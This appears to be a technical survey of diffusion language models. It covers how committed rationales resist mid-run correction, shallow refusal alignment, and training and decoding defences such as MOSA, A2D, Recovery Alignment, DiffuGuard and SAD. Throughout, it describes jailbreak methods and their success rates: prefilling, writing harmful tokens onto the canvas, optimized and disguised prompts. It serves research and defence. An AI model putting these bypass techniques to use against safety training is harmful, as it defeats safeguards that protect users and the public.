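A rationale written under corrupted evidence shifted the answer towards the planted error even when the correct passage was on the canvas, and a rationale written under correct evidence protected against a corrupted passage. Swapping the rationales changed accuracy by 17.8 points, averaged over both directions. Shuffling the transplanted tokens more than removed their effect, a difference of 28.3 points. The shuffled tokens were the same words and filled the same set of positions on the canvas, so their order must matter. But shuffled text is also less fluent, so the comparison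 can't separate the effect of what the rationale says from the effect of how natural it looks.

The first row is perhaps the most surprising, because the models did 26 points worse with their own rationale than with none, even though correct evidence was on the canvas from step 2. The early evidence evidently didn't stop them from writing reasoning that led away from it.

If the old decision depended on only a few tokens, a system could reopen those and keep the rest. Liao and Li looked for such tokens on 50 questions with Dream and LLaDA. They blanked each rationale token in turn, measured how much the probability of the old answer changed, and reopened the tokens with the largest effects along with the answer. Under correct evidence, accuracy was 46 percent with only the answer reopened, 49 percent with a quarter of the rationale also reopened, 66 percent with half, 70 percent with three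 quarters, and 99 percent with all of it. The ranking was better than chance, since reopening a random three quarters gave about 59 percent. But leaving just the 16 least influential tokens in place still lowered accuracy by 29 points compared with reopening the whole rationale.

One plausible reason is redundancy. If the rationale names the wrong person twice, blanking either mention changes little, because the other still supports the answer. A method that tests one token at a time would then underrate both mentions.

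A different ranking worked worse, although it had looked more promising. It scored each rationale token by how much its probability changed when the answer was hidden, and a quarter of the tokens accounted for 97 percent of the total effect. Reopening those tokens was no better than reopening the same number at random, so this ranking evidently does not identify the tokens that the answer depends on.

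### Free-form answers

Choosing among four letters is an artificial task, so Liao and Li repeated the comparison on 100 new questions with no options and no suggested answer. The model had 16 positions for a short answer, which had to match the reference exactly. They also tried starting again with the evidence in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly when the evidence was correct.

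| Model | Answer reopened | Answer and rationale reopened | Fresh start, evidence in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 65 | 66 | 64 |
| LLaDA | 8 | 54 | 57 |
| iLLaDA | 4 | 67 | 70 |

Reopening the rationale raised accuracy by 46 points in LLaDA, 63 in iLLaDA and 1 in Dream. These gains are measured against accuracy after a reset without evidence, which was zero for all three models. With corrupted evidence, the share of answers that matched the planted false one rose by 25 points in LLaDA, 44 in iLLaDA and 2 in Dream.

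Dream's result is an exception. On the multiple-choice questions it had gained 33 points from reopening the rationale, so earlier text can hold the same model back in one format but not in another, and nobody has yet explained why.

For the other two models, the set-up may have made the old rationale especially hard to override. Until step 20, the evidence slot contained a notice that no verified passage was available. A rationale written during those steps could easily repeat the notice, and a model that then completes "no source confirms this, so the answer is" is unlikely to name anyone. Outdated text would still be controlling the answer, but through a repeated notice rather than a chain of mistaken reasoning.

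The path reset does about as well as starting over (last column). At temperature zero the two are nearly the same, because a path reset leaves only the evidence on the canvas. In the arithmetic experiment, each pair of runs received the same evidence, one at step 2 and the other at step 20. After a path reset, the two runs ended in identical text in all 300 pairs, whereas after an answer reset their answers differed in 27 percent of pairs.

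Starting over also discards text that was already good. When Dream had received correct evidence at step 2 of the arithmetic task, it scored 64 percent if its rationale was kept and 38 percent if it was blanked. Dream had to refill 96 positions in the few remaining steps, which may be why the new rationale was worse.

### Corrigibility in a narrow sense

Liao and Li call a run "corrigible" when the evidence now on the canvas can still control the decision, even though the model has already committed other text. In AI safety, the word usually describes a system that lets its operators correct it or shut it down. The experiments don't test that, because they contain no shutdown instruction and no goal that a correction would threaten. Under Liao and Li's definition, a run that adopts a planted falsehood counts as corrigible, so a system that revises text in response to new information needs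 a separate way to decide which information to trust.

Correcting a model partway through generation may require revising the reasoning as well as the answer. A search result, a failed test or an objection from a human reviewer can arrive while the answer is still blank and have no effect. Developers can't judge from the share of blank positions whether it is too late for a correction. They would have to insert it and see whether the answer changes.

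When the reasoning must be discarded, the simplest remedy is to stop the run and start again with the correction in the prompt. In the free-form test, this took 32 further passes, the same as a path reset. Ranking the tokens for a partial reset took up to 65 passes, about twice as many as writing the whole response again, which is too many to make a partial reset worthwhile.

Longer outputs are also harder to revise. Google DeepMind reports that DiffusionGemma, with its reasoning mode on, averaged about 4,000 tokens per response on seven benchmarks, which is roughly 16 canvases. By the time the model reaches the answer, almost all its reasoning is in canvases that can no longer change. To correct a mistake in that reasoning, a system would have to discard the finished canvases from the mistake onwards and write them again, as it would with an autoregressive model. Liao and Li note that autoregressive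 models can also stick to their earlier text.

It's unclear whether models that revise by themselves would do better within a canvas. Liao and Li tested only models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, with rationales of at most 96 tokens and decoders that never revise a token. Token editing and uniform diffusion could in principle replace an outdated rationale without a reset. But this may not work, because both evaluate each token in the context of the rest of the text. In a coherent but mistaken rationale, every token fits its neighbours, so there may be no single replacement probable enough to be accepted. This could easily be tested on LLaDA 2.1 and DiffusionGemma by writing the evidence onto a half-finished canvas, blanking nothing, and counting how often the answer changes.

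## Safety training when tokens can appear in any order

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and the refusals tend to open with the same few words. When researchers gave Llama-2-7B-Chat, an autoregressive model, 330 harmful instructions, 96 percent of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi, Panda and colleagues showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that refusal training mostly changes the model's predictions for these opening tokens and leaves its later predictions nearly as they were. They call the result shallow alignment. In a diffusion model, the first tokens on the page need not be the first ones the model commits, so "the first few tokens" could mean either.

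### Shallow alignment in autoregressive models

Let $r$ be a harmful request and $h$ a harmful response to it. By the chain rule,

$$p(h \mid r) = p(h^1 \mid r)\; p(h^{>1} \mid r, h^1)$$

Training can bring this product to zero by changing only the first factor. In the extreme case, the second factor stays at 1, and the model would write the whole harmful response once its first token was in place. Ordinary training does little to lower the second factor. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, and reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, which soon all open with a refusal.

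Qi and colleagues compared aligned models with their base versions, token by token, along harmful answers that another model had written. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. They also found that opening with a refusal is nearly enough to make a base model behave safely. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 69 percent of the instructions, but to only 2 percent when its response was made to begin "I apologize, but I cannot".

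Attackers can exploit the same dependence. Prefilling attacks, which control the opening of the response, drew harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat on 42 percent of adversarial test prompts with 5 prefilled tokens and 57 percent with 40. Qi and colleagues trained the model on 256 "safety recovery examples", in which a refusal follows up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The attack success rates fell to 2.8 and 4.5 percent, and the model's general helpfulness score hardly changed.

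Later work has extended alignment further into the response in other ways. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal state reflects harmfulness more clearly as a harmful response gets longer, although the signal is clear only at special marker tokens inserted into the text.

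### First on the page or first in time

A diffusion model's alignment could be shallow in position, meaning that safety depends on the opening words, or shallow in time, meaning that it depends on the tokens the model commits to first. Normal runs can't distinguish the two. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tracked the words "sorry" and "can't" in refusals by LLaDA and Dream. Both words typically became the network's top prediction within the first 8 percent of steps and the first 8 percent of positions, as expected of models that tend to generate from left to right.

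Changing the order separates the two. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, repeated the token-by-token comparison on LLaDA with 150 harmful prompts and harmful responses written by the base model. They revealed each response one token at a time and measured, at every step,

$$D\Big(p_{\text{aligned}}(x^{i} \mid r, h^{S})\;\Big\|\;p_{\text{base}}(x^{i} \mid r, h^{S})\Big)$$

where $S$ is the set of positions revealed so far and $i$ is the next one. They did this in left-to-right, confidence-first and random order. In all three, the divergence was high in the earliest steps and then fell quickly.

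When tokens are generated in random order, the opening words are filled in at scattered times, so an effect tied to the opening of the response would be spread over the whole run. The divergence still faded after the first steps, which suggests that LLaDA's alignment acts mainly in the early steps, whichever words they fill in. The likely cause is the same as in autoregressive models: refusal training includes fully masked responses and partly masked refusals, but never a response that already contains part of a harmful answer.

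The size of the drop in divergence is harder to interpret. As more of a text appears, any two competent models will tend to agree on the missing words, so some of the divergence would disappear even if alignment affected every stage of generation equally. The tuned model also differs from the base model in style and format, not just in safety. Running the same comparison on harmless responses would show how much of the early peak is related to refusing.

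Wang and colleagues tested timing more directly by committing a single refusal word at a chosen step. In the base models, doing this in the first few steps lowered the attack success rate, but it made little difference after step 8. They call this "shallow-step alignment". The test has a flaw because the system intervened only if a refusal word was already the top prediction at some blank. If fewer runs met that condition at later steps, the effect would fade partly because there were fewer interventions.

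### The argument for training the middle

In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) argue instead that the tendency to generate from left to right gives the defender an advantage. They reason that because diffusion models write roughly in sequence, an attacker who can only send prompts mainly influences the opening of a response. The response's safety depends most on its middle, which the defender can reach through training, so they recommend that developers train the middle.

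#### Models write roughly in sequence

Xie and colleagues had LLaDA write 128-token responses in 32 steps and recorded the average position of the tokens committed at each step. The average rose almost linearly, at nearly the same rate for harmless and adversarial prompts. Dream showed the same left-to-right tendency, as did MMaDA, a diffusion model that also handles images.

This agrees with the other measurements for ordinary prose, but not for every task. Kendall's tau was about zero when DiffusionGemma wrote JSON, so a defence that relies on the middle being generated late has less support there. The order also depends on the decoding rule, which the model's operator can change after safety training.

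#### Attackers mainly reach the opening

To test this premise, Xie and colleagues used an attack that optimizes the prompt automatically. It succeeded on 33 percent of 100 harmful questions when it aimed at the first token of the response and on 2 percent when it aimed at the thirtieth. Asking the model in plain words to put a given phrase at a given place in the middle of the response didn't work either.

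One explanation for why the middle of a response is harder to control is that the model tends to generate tokens in sequence. A simpler explanation is that its predictions are uncertain far from known text, which makes distant tokens hard to control and also produces the tendency to generate in sequence. If the simpler explanation is right, the middle is protected only until some text appears nearby.

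The attacker may not need to control the middle of the response, because a model that has begun to comply will usually write a middle that matches. *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* (Yamabe and Sakuma, 2025) reports a prompt-only attack that raised LLaDA's rate of harmful answers from 2 to 58 percent.

The premise fails altogether if users can write on the canvas. Infilling interfaces let them do this, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can do it too. In Yamabe and Sakuma's tests, one attack of this kind succeeded against LLaDA 92 percent of the time.

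#### The middle matters most

Xie and colleagues placed a short phrase at different positions in LLaDA's blank output before decoding. When the phrase was at the first token, the model often began to comply but soon went back to refusing. It often began with a refusal when the phrase was at token 40, 80, 120 or 160, but then abandoned that refusal to stay consistent with the phrase ahead. The attack success rate rose as the phrase was placed later in the output.

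But the phrases at the opening expressed agreement, while those in the middle came from instructions already under way, implying that the model had complied. The difference in results could therefore come from the wording instead of the position. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on a canvas of 128 tokens and used the same wording at every position. They used a compliant phrase on the aligned models and a refusal on the base models. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

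| Start of the phrase | LLaDA Instruct, compliant phrase | Dream Instruct, compliant phrase | LLaDA Base, refusal | Dream Base, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3 | 1.9 | 86.3 | 66.5 |
| Token 1 | 93.9 | 74.1 | 7.7 | 10.9 |
| Token 16 | 71.9 | 31.6 | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Token 32 | 51.1 | 20.5 | 35.1 | 35.8 |
| Token 64 | 38.3 | 5.1 | 35.5 | 48.6 |
| Token 96 | 29.7 | 5.1 | 41.9 | 60.4 |

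Here the opening has the most influence, for both models and in both directions. This is strong evidence against the premise, but not conclusive. The compliant phrase is meant to introduce more text, and at token 96 only about two dozen tokens remain. It would also be more natural at the start of a response than in the middle. A decisive test would try both kinds of phrase at every position, with the same amount of space after each.

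Both experiments also put the phrase on the canvas before the first step, so even a phrase in the middle was there before any text was generated. A phrase in that position still raised LLaDA's rate from about 1 percent to 30 percent or more. Position matters, but text that is present early has an effect wherever it appears on the canvas.

### MOSA

The method that Xie and colleagues built on this argument is Middle-tOken Safety Alignment, or MOSA. It defines the middle as tokens 20 to 60, which is late enough to lie beyond the attacker's main influence and early enough to cut a harmful answer short. Each training step draws one refusal sentence $s^+$, which ends with EOS, and one harmful continuation $s^-$. If $\ell_k(s)$ is the log probability of sentence $s$ when it starts at position $k$, the reward is

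$$R = \max_{k}\,\ell_k(s^+) - \max_{k}\,\ell_k(s^-)$$

where $k$ runs over the window. The refusal therefore doesn't have to appear at one exact place. Training raises this reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The reward levelled off at about 15 to 18, and a value of 15 means that the refusal, in its best place, is some 3 million times as probable as the harmful sentence in its own best place.

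Training on 3,000 harmful questions took about 12 minutes on two graphics processors. Xie and colleagues then ran eight prompt-only attacks. As a control, they trained a second model the same way but rewarded refusals at the start of the response. The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over the eight attacks, on harmful requests from the AdvBench and HarmBench test sets. The averages are calculated from results scored by the researchers' own judge.

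| Model and test set | Original | Opening trained | Middle trained (MOSA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, AdvBench | 73.3 | 29.6 | 6.8 |
| LLaDA, HarmBench | 73.9 | 29.9 | 8.2 |
| Dream, AdvBench | 64.3 | 25.9 | 5.9 |

This is the best evidence for training the middle tokens, because the control model differs only in where the reward applied. Training lowered LLaDA's scores slightly, from 69.8 to 68.3 percent on GSM8K, from 66.4 to 65.9 on general knowledge and from 32.8 to 30.4 on coding. These tests didn't measure whether the model also began to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. MOSA did worst against attacks that disguise the request, up to 15 percent of which still succeeded.

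Xie and colleagues report that when MOSA stops an attack, the model starts to comply, but within a few steps a refusal appears in the middle of the canvas, and the rest of the text then becomes incoherent. Training seems to have made the refusal so probable that confidence-first decoding commits it early in these runs. If so, MOSA works partly by changing the generation order on harmful prompts, and its success may depend as much on when the refusal appears as on where.

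Another group, Yamabe and Sakuma, got much weaker results when they tested MOSA on LLaDA. Four prompt-only attacks succeeded between 27 and 78 percent of the time, compared with 44 to 93 percent against the original model. They used different attacks, questions and a different judge, so this isn't a failed replication. However, they also trained a version of LLaDA with a general reward for good responses, starting from a fully masked response and without focusing on the middle tokens. It did about as well as MOSA, so targeting the middle added very little in that comparison.

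### A2D: a refusal at every blank

Jeung and colleagues drop the idea of a special region. Their method, Any-Order, Any-Step Defense (A2D), teaches the model to predict EOS at any blank in a harmful text. Training proceeds as in ordinary masked diffusion, and only the target changes:

$$y^i = \begin{cases} \text{EOS} & \text{if the response is harmful,}\\ \text{the original token} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

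The second group contains safe responses to both harmless and harmful prompts, so the model can still learn to write a refusal in words. In a harmful response, every blank gets EOS as its target, even if the original word was harmless, such as "the". The network therefore has to base its predictions on the whole text and can't just learn a list of dangerous words.

Random masking extends safety recovery examples to a model without a fixed generation order. For a harmful answer of 100 tokens, an autoregressive model needs training only on the 100 possible beginnings. A diffusion model can be given any subset of those tokens, so random masking samples from all $2^{100}$ subsets.

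Jeung and colleagues suggest viewing the trained network as a text generator combined with a classifier. If $c$ is the prompt plus whatever is on the canvas, and $q(c)$ is the probability that it is harmful, then roughly

$$p(\text{EOS} \mid c) \approx q(c), \qquad p(v \mid c) \approx \big(1 - q(c)\big)\,p_0(v \mid c)$$

for any other token $v$, where $p_0$ is the normal prediction. Suppose the normal prediction for a blank is "the" with probability 0.6. If $q(c)$ is 0.9, "the" falls to 0.06 and EOS has 0.9. A confidence-first rule would then fill this blank early, and with EOS. The formula implies that the decoding rule speeds up the refusal, for the same reason that it fills LLaDA's canvas with padding too soon on ordinary questions.

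#### Results

The training set was small. The main text of *A2D* gives its size as 30,000 examples, but the detailed account in the appendix lists 3,021, of which 1,733 are harmful. Jeung and colleagues applied the method to models that had already been safety-trained and tested them on 160 HarmBench requests. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, by class of attack.

| Attack class | LLaDA | LLaDA with A2D | Dream | Dream with A2D |
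|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 14.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Iteratively refined prompts | 77.5 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 3.8 |
| Disguised requests | 56.5 | 16.7 | 41.5 | 9.4 |
| Prefilling | 69.6 | 1.9 | 64.0 | 0.0 |
| Writing on the canvas | 82.9 | 1.3 | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| Average | 60.2 | 6.8 | 40.2 | 2.8 |

LLaDA 1.5 improved from 58.4 to 9.1 percent. Training LLaDA to answer harmful prompts with ordinary written refusals lowered its average only to 51.5 percent, so the choice of training target strongly affects the result. A method that trains on pairs of safe and harmful answers reached 21.6 percent but used three times as much computation per training step.

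The averages make A2D look slightly better than it is, because they include prefilling and canvas attacks, which give the model harmful text just as A2D's training does. On the three prompt-only classes, which that training didn't include, LLaDA's average still falls from 49.5 to 10.4 percent, a large improvement.

With A2D, the gap between LLaDA 1.5 and the base model also stayed wide to the end of the response in all three orders, so the gap doesn't have to fade late in a response. This result doesn't establish that shallow alignment caused all of the fade in the earlier measurement.

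Jeung and colleagues then tested LLaDA with A2D in five decoding orders. Canvas attacks succeeded at most 1.3 percent of the time in every order, but the success rate of iteratively refined prompts varied from 8.8 percent in right-to-left order to 22.5 percent in left-to-right order. This may be because free orders give EOS more chances. They can place a confident EOS anywhere on the canvas immediately, whereas strict left-to-right decoding considers only the leftmost blank. This seems more likely than another possible reason, that random masking almost never produces the pattern of left-to-right writing, because prefilling produces the same pattern and A2D handles it well.

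#### Capability and over-refusal

The table compares scores in percent before and after A2D. Each is an average over several benchmarks.

| Model | General knowledge and reasoning | Math and science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 66.6 → 66.2 | 41.4 → 40.6 | 32.6 → 35.0 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 66.4 → 66.9 | 46.9 → 44.8 | 32.0 → 35.6 |
| Dream | 63.0 → 62.2 | 57.2 → 55.9 | 57.4 → 57.4 |

EOS works better as a refusal signal than other tokens. When Jeung and colleagues trained the model to emit "the", "claim" or an unused symbol instead, the attack success rates were similar, but the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was between 55 and 61 percent rather than 63. They point out that a diffusion model already writes long runs of EOS as padding, so training it to refuse with EOS interferes less with the rest of its language.

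A model trained to stop might also refuse harmless questions. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, A2D caused no refusals. On 70 long prompts of the same kind, LLaDA answered 39 before the training and 33 after it, LLaDA 1.5 went from 32 to 38, and Dream went from 10 to 9. Dream already refused most of these prompts before the training. With so few prompts, changes of this size could be due to chance.

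The refusal is also less helpful than a written one, because a response of only EOS tokens is blank and one that stops halfway gives the user no reason for the refusal.

#### EOS as a warning signal

With A2D, an operator can monitor the probability of EOS, which rises when the text turns harmful. It is high from the first step for an openly harmful request, but for a disguised one it can start low and jump once harmful content begins to appear. The model then fills the remaining blanks with EOS.

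An operator can use the probability of the end-of-sequence token (EOS) to stop a run before the model writes anything. Jeung and colleagues read this probability at the leftmost blank in the first step and ended the run if it exceeded a threshold. They chose the leftmost blank because a short, harmless reply such as "okay" also has EOS in all the later positions. With a threshold of 0.9, LLaDA 1.5 refused the AdvBench requests 6 times faster and wrongly refused 1.6 percent of the XSTest questions. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 made refusals 19.3 times faster but somewhat increased wrong refusals. The speed-up applies only to refusals, and the check uses only the prompt, so it can't catch a request whose harm becomes apparent during writing.

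Attacks aimed at the EOS mechanism itself succeeded 12.5 to 13.1 percent of the time against LLaDA, compared with 17.5 percent for the attack they built on. All of this assumes that the operator controls the decoder, but users control it when they run a model with open weights.

The principle also applies to autoregressive models. A simple version, which trains them to emit EOS after a harmful beginning, lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 27.4 to 4.1 percent for Qwen2.5 and from 33.8 to 15.0 percent for Llama 3.1.

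### Training models to recover

Yamabe and Sakuma also train on canvases that already contain harmful tokens, but they want the model to finish with a proper answer. Their method, Recovery Alignment, takes a harmful response, blanks out most of it and has the model fill in the gaps. A separate reward model scores the finished text for safety and usefulness. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that JustGRPO also uses, then raises the probability of high-scoring completions.

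The number of harmful tokens left on the canvas grows during training. If the run has $S$ training steps, the canvas at training step $s$ looks as it would after

$$t = \left\lfloor t_{\min} + \frac{s}{S}\,(t_{\max} - t_{\min}) \right\rfloor$$

denoising steps that had all gone wrong. With 128 tokens and 128 steps, that is about one harmful token per step. This gradual schedule worked better than choosing $t$ at random or fixing it at the maximum. When the maximum was too high, the model learned to collect reward with meaningless text.

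The table gives attack success rates (%) for LLaDA on 100 JailbreakBench requests. "Reward only" is the version trained from a blank canvas.

| Test | Original | MOSA | Reward only | Recovery Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 harmful token on the canvas | 17.3 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| About 8 harmful tokens | 68.7 | 46.0 | 49.0 | 3.0 |
| About 32 harmful tokens | 96.7 | 94.7 | 92.3 | 50.7 |
| Strongest canvas attack | 92.0 | 86.7 | 82.3 | 35.7 |
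| Optimized prompts | 58.0 | 28.0 | 25.0 | 11.3 |
| Iteratively refined prompts | 44.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 | 10.0 |
| Conversations over several turns | 81.3 | 66.3 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
| Disguised requests | 92.7 | 77.7 | 75.7 | 72.3 |

The last two columns use the same reward and differ in whether the model practised on contaminated canvases. That practice accounts for most of the improvement when the canvas contains harmful tokens, and it also helps against several prompt-only attacks. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest, plausibly, that any successful attack has to put harmful tokens on the canvas at some point, which gives a model that has learned to recover another chance to refuse. Disguised requests remain a problem because the model can't recover if it doesn't recognize them as harmful.

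LLaDA's average over eleven capability benchmarks rose from 52.2 to 52.6, but its score on one of them, HumanEval, fell from 22.0 to 17.1. The method was less effective on MMaDA, which had little safety to begin with, and the strongest canvas attack still succeeded 70 percent of the time.

LLaDA never changes a committed token, so any recovery has to fit around the harmful ones. When they fill 32 of 128 positions, hardly any safe text fits. EOS tokens avoid this problem because they don't have to make sense next to their neighbours, which may be why A2D does better when much of the canvas is already harmful. In Jeung and colleagues' own tests on JailbreakBench, A2D lowered the success rate of the same canvas attack on LLaDA from 87.5 to 1.3 percent. The canvas lengths differed, so the comparison with 35.7 percent is rough. Models that can replace tokens, such as LLaDA 2.1 and DiffusionGemma,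 might recover better, but none of these studies tested them.

### Where MOSA and A2D agree and conflict

MOSA and A2D both assume that training a model to refuse at the start of its response isn't enough, and both use EOS to limit the damage when that refusal fails. They differ on whether a defender can rely on the generation order. MOSA treats the tendency to generate from left to right as a lasting feature that keeps attackers from manipulating the middle of the response, while A2D assumes that harmful text can appear at any position and any step.

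The evidence favours A2D's assumption. The model's lean towards a particular generation order varies with the task and the decoding rule, and access to the canvas removes the barrier that MOSA depends on. When the wording was held constant, the opening had more influence than the middle. MOSA also trains only from a blank canvas, and Yamabe and Sakuma's results suggest that this matters more than the choice of position.

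No one has compared the two methods in the same test, however. An experiment could separate the effect of token position from the effect of harmful text in the training canvas by training A2D with EOS targets only at tokens 20 to 60, and MOSA on canvases that already hold harmful text. For a service that accepts only prompts, MOSA's published results are about as good as A2D's, so the choice between them remains open until someone runs such an experiment.

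## Safety checks during denoising

A developer can also defend a diffusion model without retraining it, by changing the decoding rule or correcting the canvas between steps. Even without these defenses, many attacks designed for autoregressive models draw few harmful answers from diffusion models.

### Resistance to attacks designed for autoregressive models

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, tested LLaDA 1.5 with GCG, an attack that automatically optimizes the wording of a prompt. The attack succeeded 16 percent of the time on the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, compared with about 50 percent in another group's tests on the autoregressive Llama 3 8B. LLaDA 1.5 had to write strictly left to right in this test, so a free generation order can't explain its resistance.

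They then tried attacks that only send prompts. Two of these, which use a second model to improve the prompt, succeeded 5 to 18 percent of the time on LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream. But plain requests with no attack succeeded 15 percent of the time on LLaDA. On the 400 requests of HarmBench, one of the attacks succeeded less often on LLaDA (8 percent) than plain requests did (22 percent), probably because it was a poor fit for the model. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) also attributes the early reports of robustness to incompatible attacks.

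He and colleagues suggest instead that denoising filters out harmful text. Let $D_t$ be the probability that the canvas is unsafe with $t$ steps to go. They assume that each step multiplies this probability by at most some factor $\alpha_t$ below 1. If an attack makes the canvas unsafe with probability $\delta$ when $t^*$ steps remain, then

$$D_0 \le \delta \prod_{t=1}^{t^*} \alpha_t$$

With $\delta = 1$, a constant factor of 0.95 and 32 steps, the final text is unsafe at most 19 percent of the time.

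The argument depends almost entirely on this assumption, and the evidence for it is thin. He and colleagues drew samples at each step and counted a sample as safe if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". The share without such a phrase fell as denoising went on. But a draft from the first few steps is unlikely to contain any complete phrase, so this share would fall in every run that ends in a refusal, even if the refusal was determined from the start. They also saw "Sure" appear early and later be replaced by a refusal. LLaDA's standard decoder never changes a committed token, so these were presumably provisional predictions. The resistance also fails against one simple kind of prompt, which drew harmful answers from LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5 more than three quarters of the time.

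Harmful tokens that reach the canvas tend to stay harmful. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, scored LLaDA's tokens by how far the network's internal states pointed in a direction associated with harmful requests. In successful attacks, 80 percent of the tokens that were risky when committed were still risky 32 steps later, and 72 percent were after 96 steps. Even in failed attacks, the figures were 64 and 60 percent. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model filters out harmful tokens at every step.

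### How confidence-first decoding can favour compliance

In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) trace part of the models' weakness to the decoding rule. When they gave LLaDA disguised harmful requests, one of its deeper layers favoured refusal words such as "sorry" at some positions and compliant words such as "here" at others in the same step. If a compliant word scores slightly higher, confidence-first decoding commits it, and every later prediction has to fit it.

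One experiment tested how strongly early tokens bind later ones by forcing the first position to "Sorry" at different points in a 64-step run. Forcing it earlier lowered the attack success rate more. The order bias probably contributes to this result, because by the middle of the run the model has usually written the words just after the opening. A late "Sorry" is then followed by the start of a compliant answer.

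Committing positions at random lowered LLaDA's attack success rate on disguised requests from 24.0 to 20.7 percent, but it also lowered GSM8K accuracy from 74.7 to 63.9 percent. DiffuGuard, the defence that Li and colleagues built, therefore adds only some randomness and reduces it over the run. At step $n$ of $N$, it ranks each candidate by

$$(1-\alpha_n)\,p_i + \alpha_n R_i, \qquad \alpha_n = \alpha_0\left(1 - \frac{n-1}{N-1}\right)$$

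where $p_i$ is the model's confidence and $R_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose "here" has a confidence of 0.62, "sorry" has 0.58, and only one of them can go in. Without noise, "here" always wins. With $\alpha_n = 0.3$, "sorry" wins about 41 percent of the time. The noise works in both directions, though, and would displace a leading "sorry" just as often.

On LLaDA, this randomness alone lowered the rate on disguised requests to 21.0 percent, with 71.7 percent accuracy on GSM8K. A constant noise level of 0.3 was equally safe but lowered GSM8K accuracy to 67.6 percent, so concentrating the randomness in the early steps preserves some accuracy.

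### Steering the blanks away from unsafe text

The Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD) changes the token probabilities instead of the order. Suppose the text behind a half-finished canvas is unsafe with probability $\pi$. The model's prediction $p$ is then a mixture of a safe and an unsafe prediction, $p = (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{safe}} + \pi\,p_{\text{unsafe}}$, and solving for the safe part gives

$$p_{\text{safe}} = p + \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\big(p - p_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

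The identity is exact, but nobody knows $\pi$ or $p_{\text{unsafe}}$. Yusuf and colleagues estimate the unsafe prediction from 500 to 1,000 unsafe reference texts. At each step, they give more weight to the references that best match the canvas so far, and average the tokens that these references have at each position. They then apply the correction to the log probabilities:

$$p_{\text{SAD}}(v) \;\propto\; \frac{p(v)^{1+\beta}}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(v)^{\beta}}$$

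This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with a negative strength. If the model gives two words 0.5 each and the references give them 0.8 and 0.2, then $\beta = 1$ changes the model's probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8. In practice, $\beta$ is a hand-tuned constant times a measure of how well the references match. Yusuf and colleagues state that the method is not a safety certificate. The method compares texts position by position, so a harmful sentence that starts one word later than in the reference would match poorly.

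SAD acts on all the blanks without a separate detector to trigger it, usually during the first quarter of the steps, because later intervention had little effect. On prompts chosen to elicit toxic text, it lowered the share of unsafe continuations from 19.8 to 14.8 percent for LLaDA's base model and from 38.4 to 32.6 percent for a smaller masked diffusion model. The smaller model's answers to harmless prompts matched reference texts about as closely as before. Guiding 64 of 256 steps slowed LLaDA's text generation by about 18 percent.

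On disguised harmful requests, SAD had the side effect of lowering the instruction-tuned LLaDA's refusal rate from 87.4 to 6.6 percent, while the model's attack success rate barely changed, from 4.6 to 4.2 percent. The reason is unclear, but the model may have given harmless answers instead of refusing, written nonsense, or refused in words that the phrase-based detector missed.

Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Strike Back*, make the correction selective. Their method, SADDER, reads the network's internal state $h$ at every blank and computes

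$$s = \langle h - m,\; \hat v\rangle$$

where $\hat v$ points from the average state for safe responses to the average for harmful ones, and $m$ is the midpoint between the two. A positive score means that the blank is closer to the harmful average, and SADDER applies the SAD correction only there. This takes no extra passes through the network.

The table gives the percentage of unsafe continuations from base models on two sets of prompts. The last column gives the results for a simple alternative, which generates eight complete continuations and keeps the one that a separate scorer rates safest.

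| Model and prompts | Unmodified | SAD | SADDER | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, RealToxicityPrompts | 38.6 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 19.0 |
| LLaDA, BeaverTails | 38.6 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 18.6 |
| Dream, RealToxicityPrompts | 46.8 | 33.4 | 35.9 | 24.6 |
| Dream, BeaverTails | 38.7 | 22.7 | 34.1 | 20.0 |

SADDER is safer than SAD in only one of the four rows, but it does less damage to the quality of the text. On harmless prompts, SAD raised the perplexity of LLaDA's text from 17.5 to 30.0 with its settings for the first prompt set and to 47.1 with its settings for the second. With SADDER, the figures were 18.4 and 27.8. Choosing the best of eight outputs was safer than both methods and did little damage to the text, but it took 256 passes instead of 32.

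The score itself may not be very informative. Yusuf and colleagues compared SADDER with a control that corrected the same number of blanks, chosen at random. SADDER beat the control by 3.3 points on LLaDA with the first prompt set, but the control was 3.4 points better on Dream with BeaverTails. Two other comparisons showed no clear difference.

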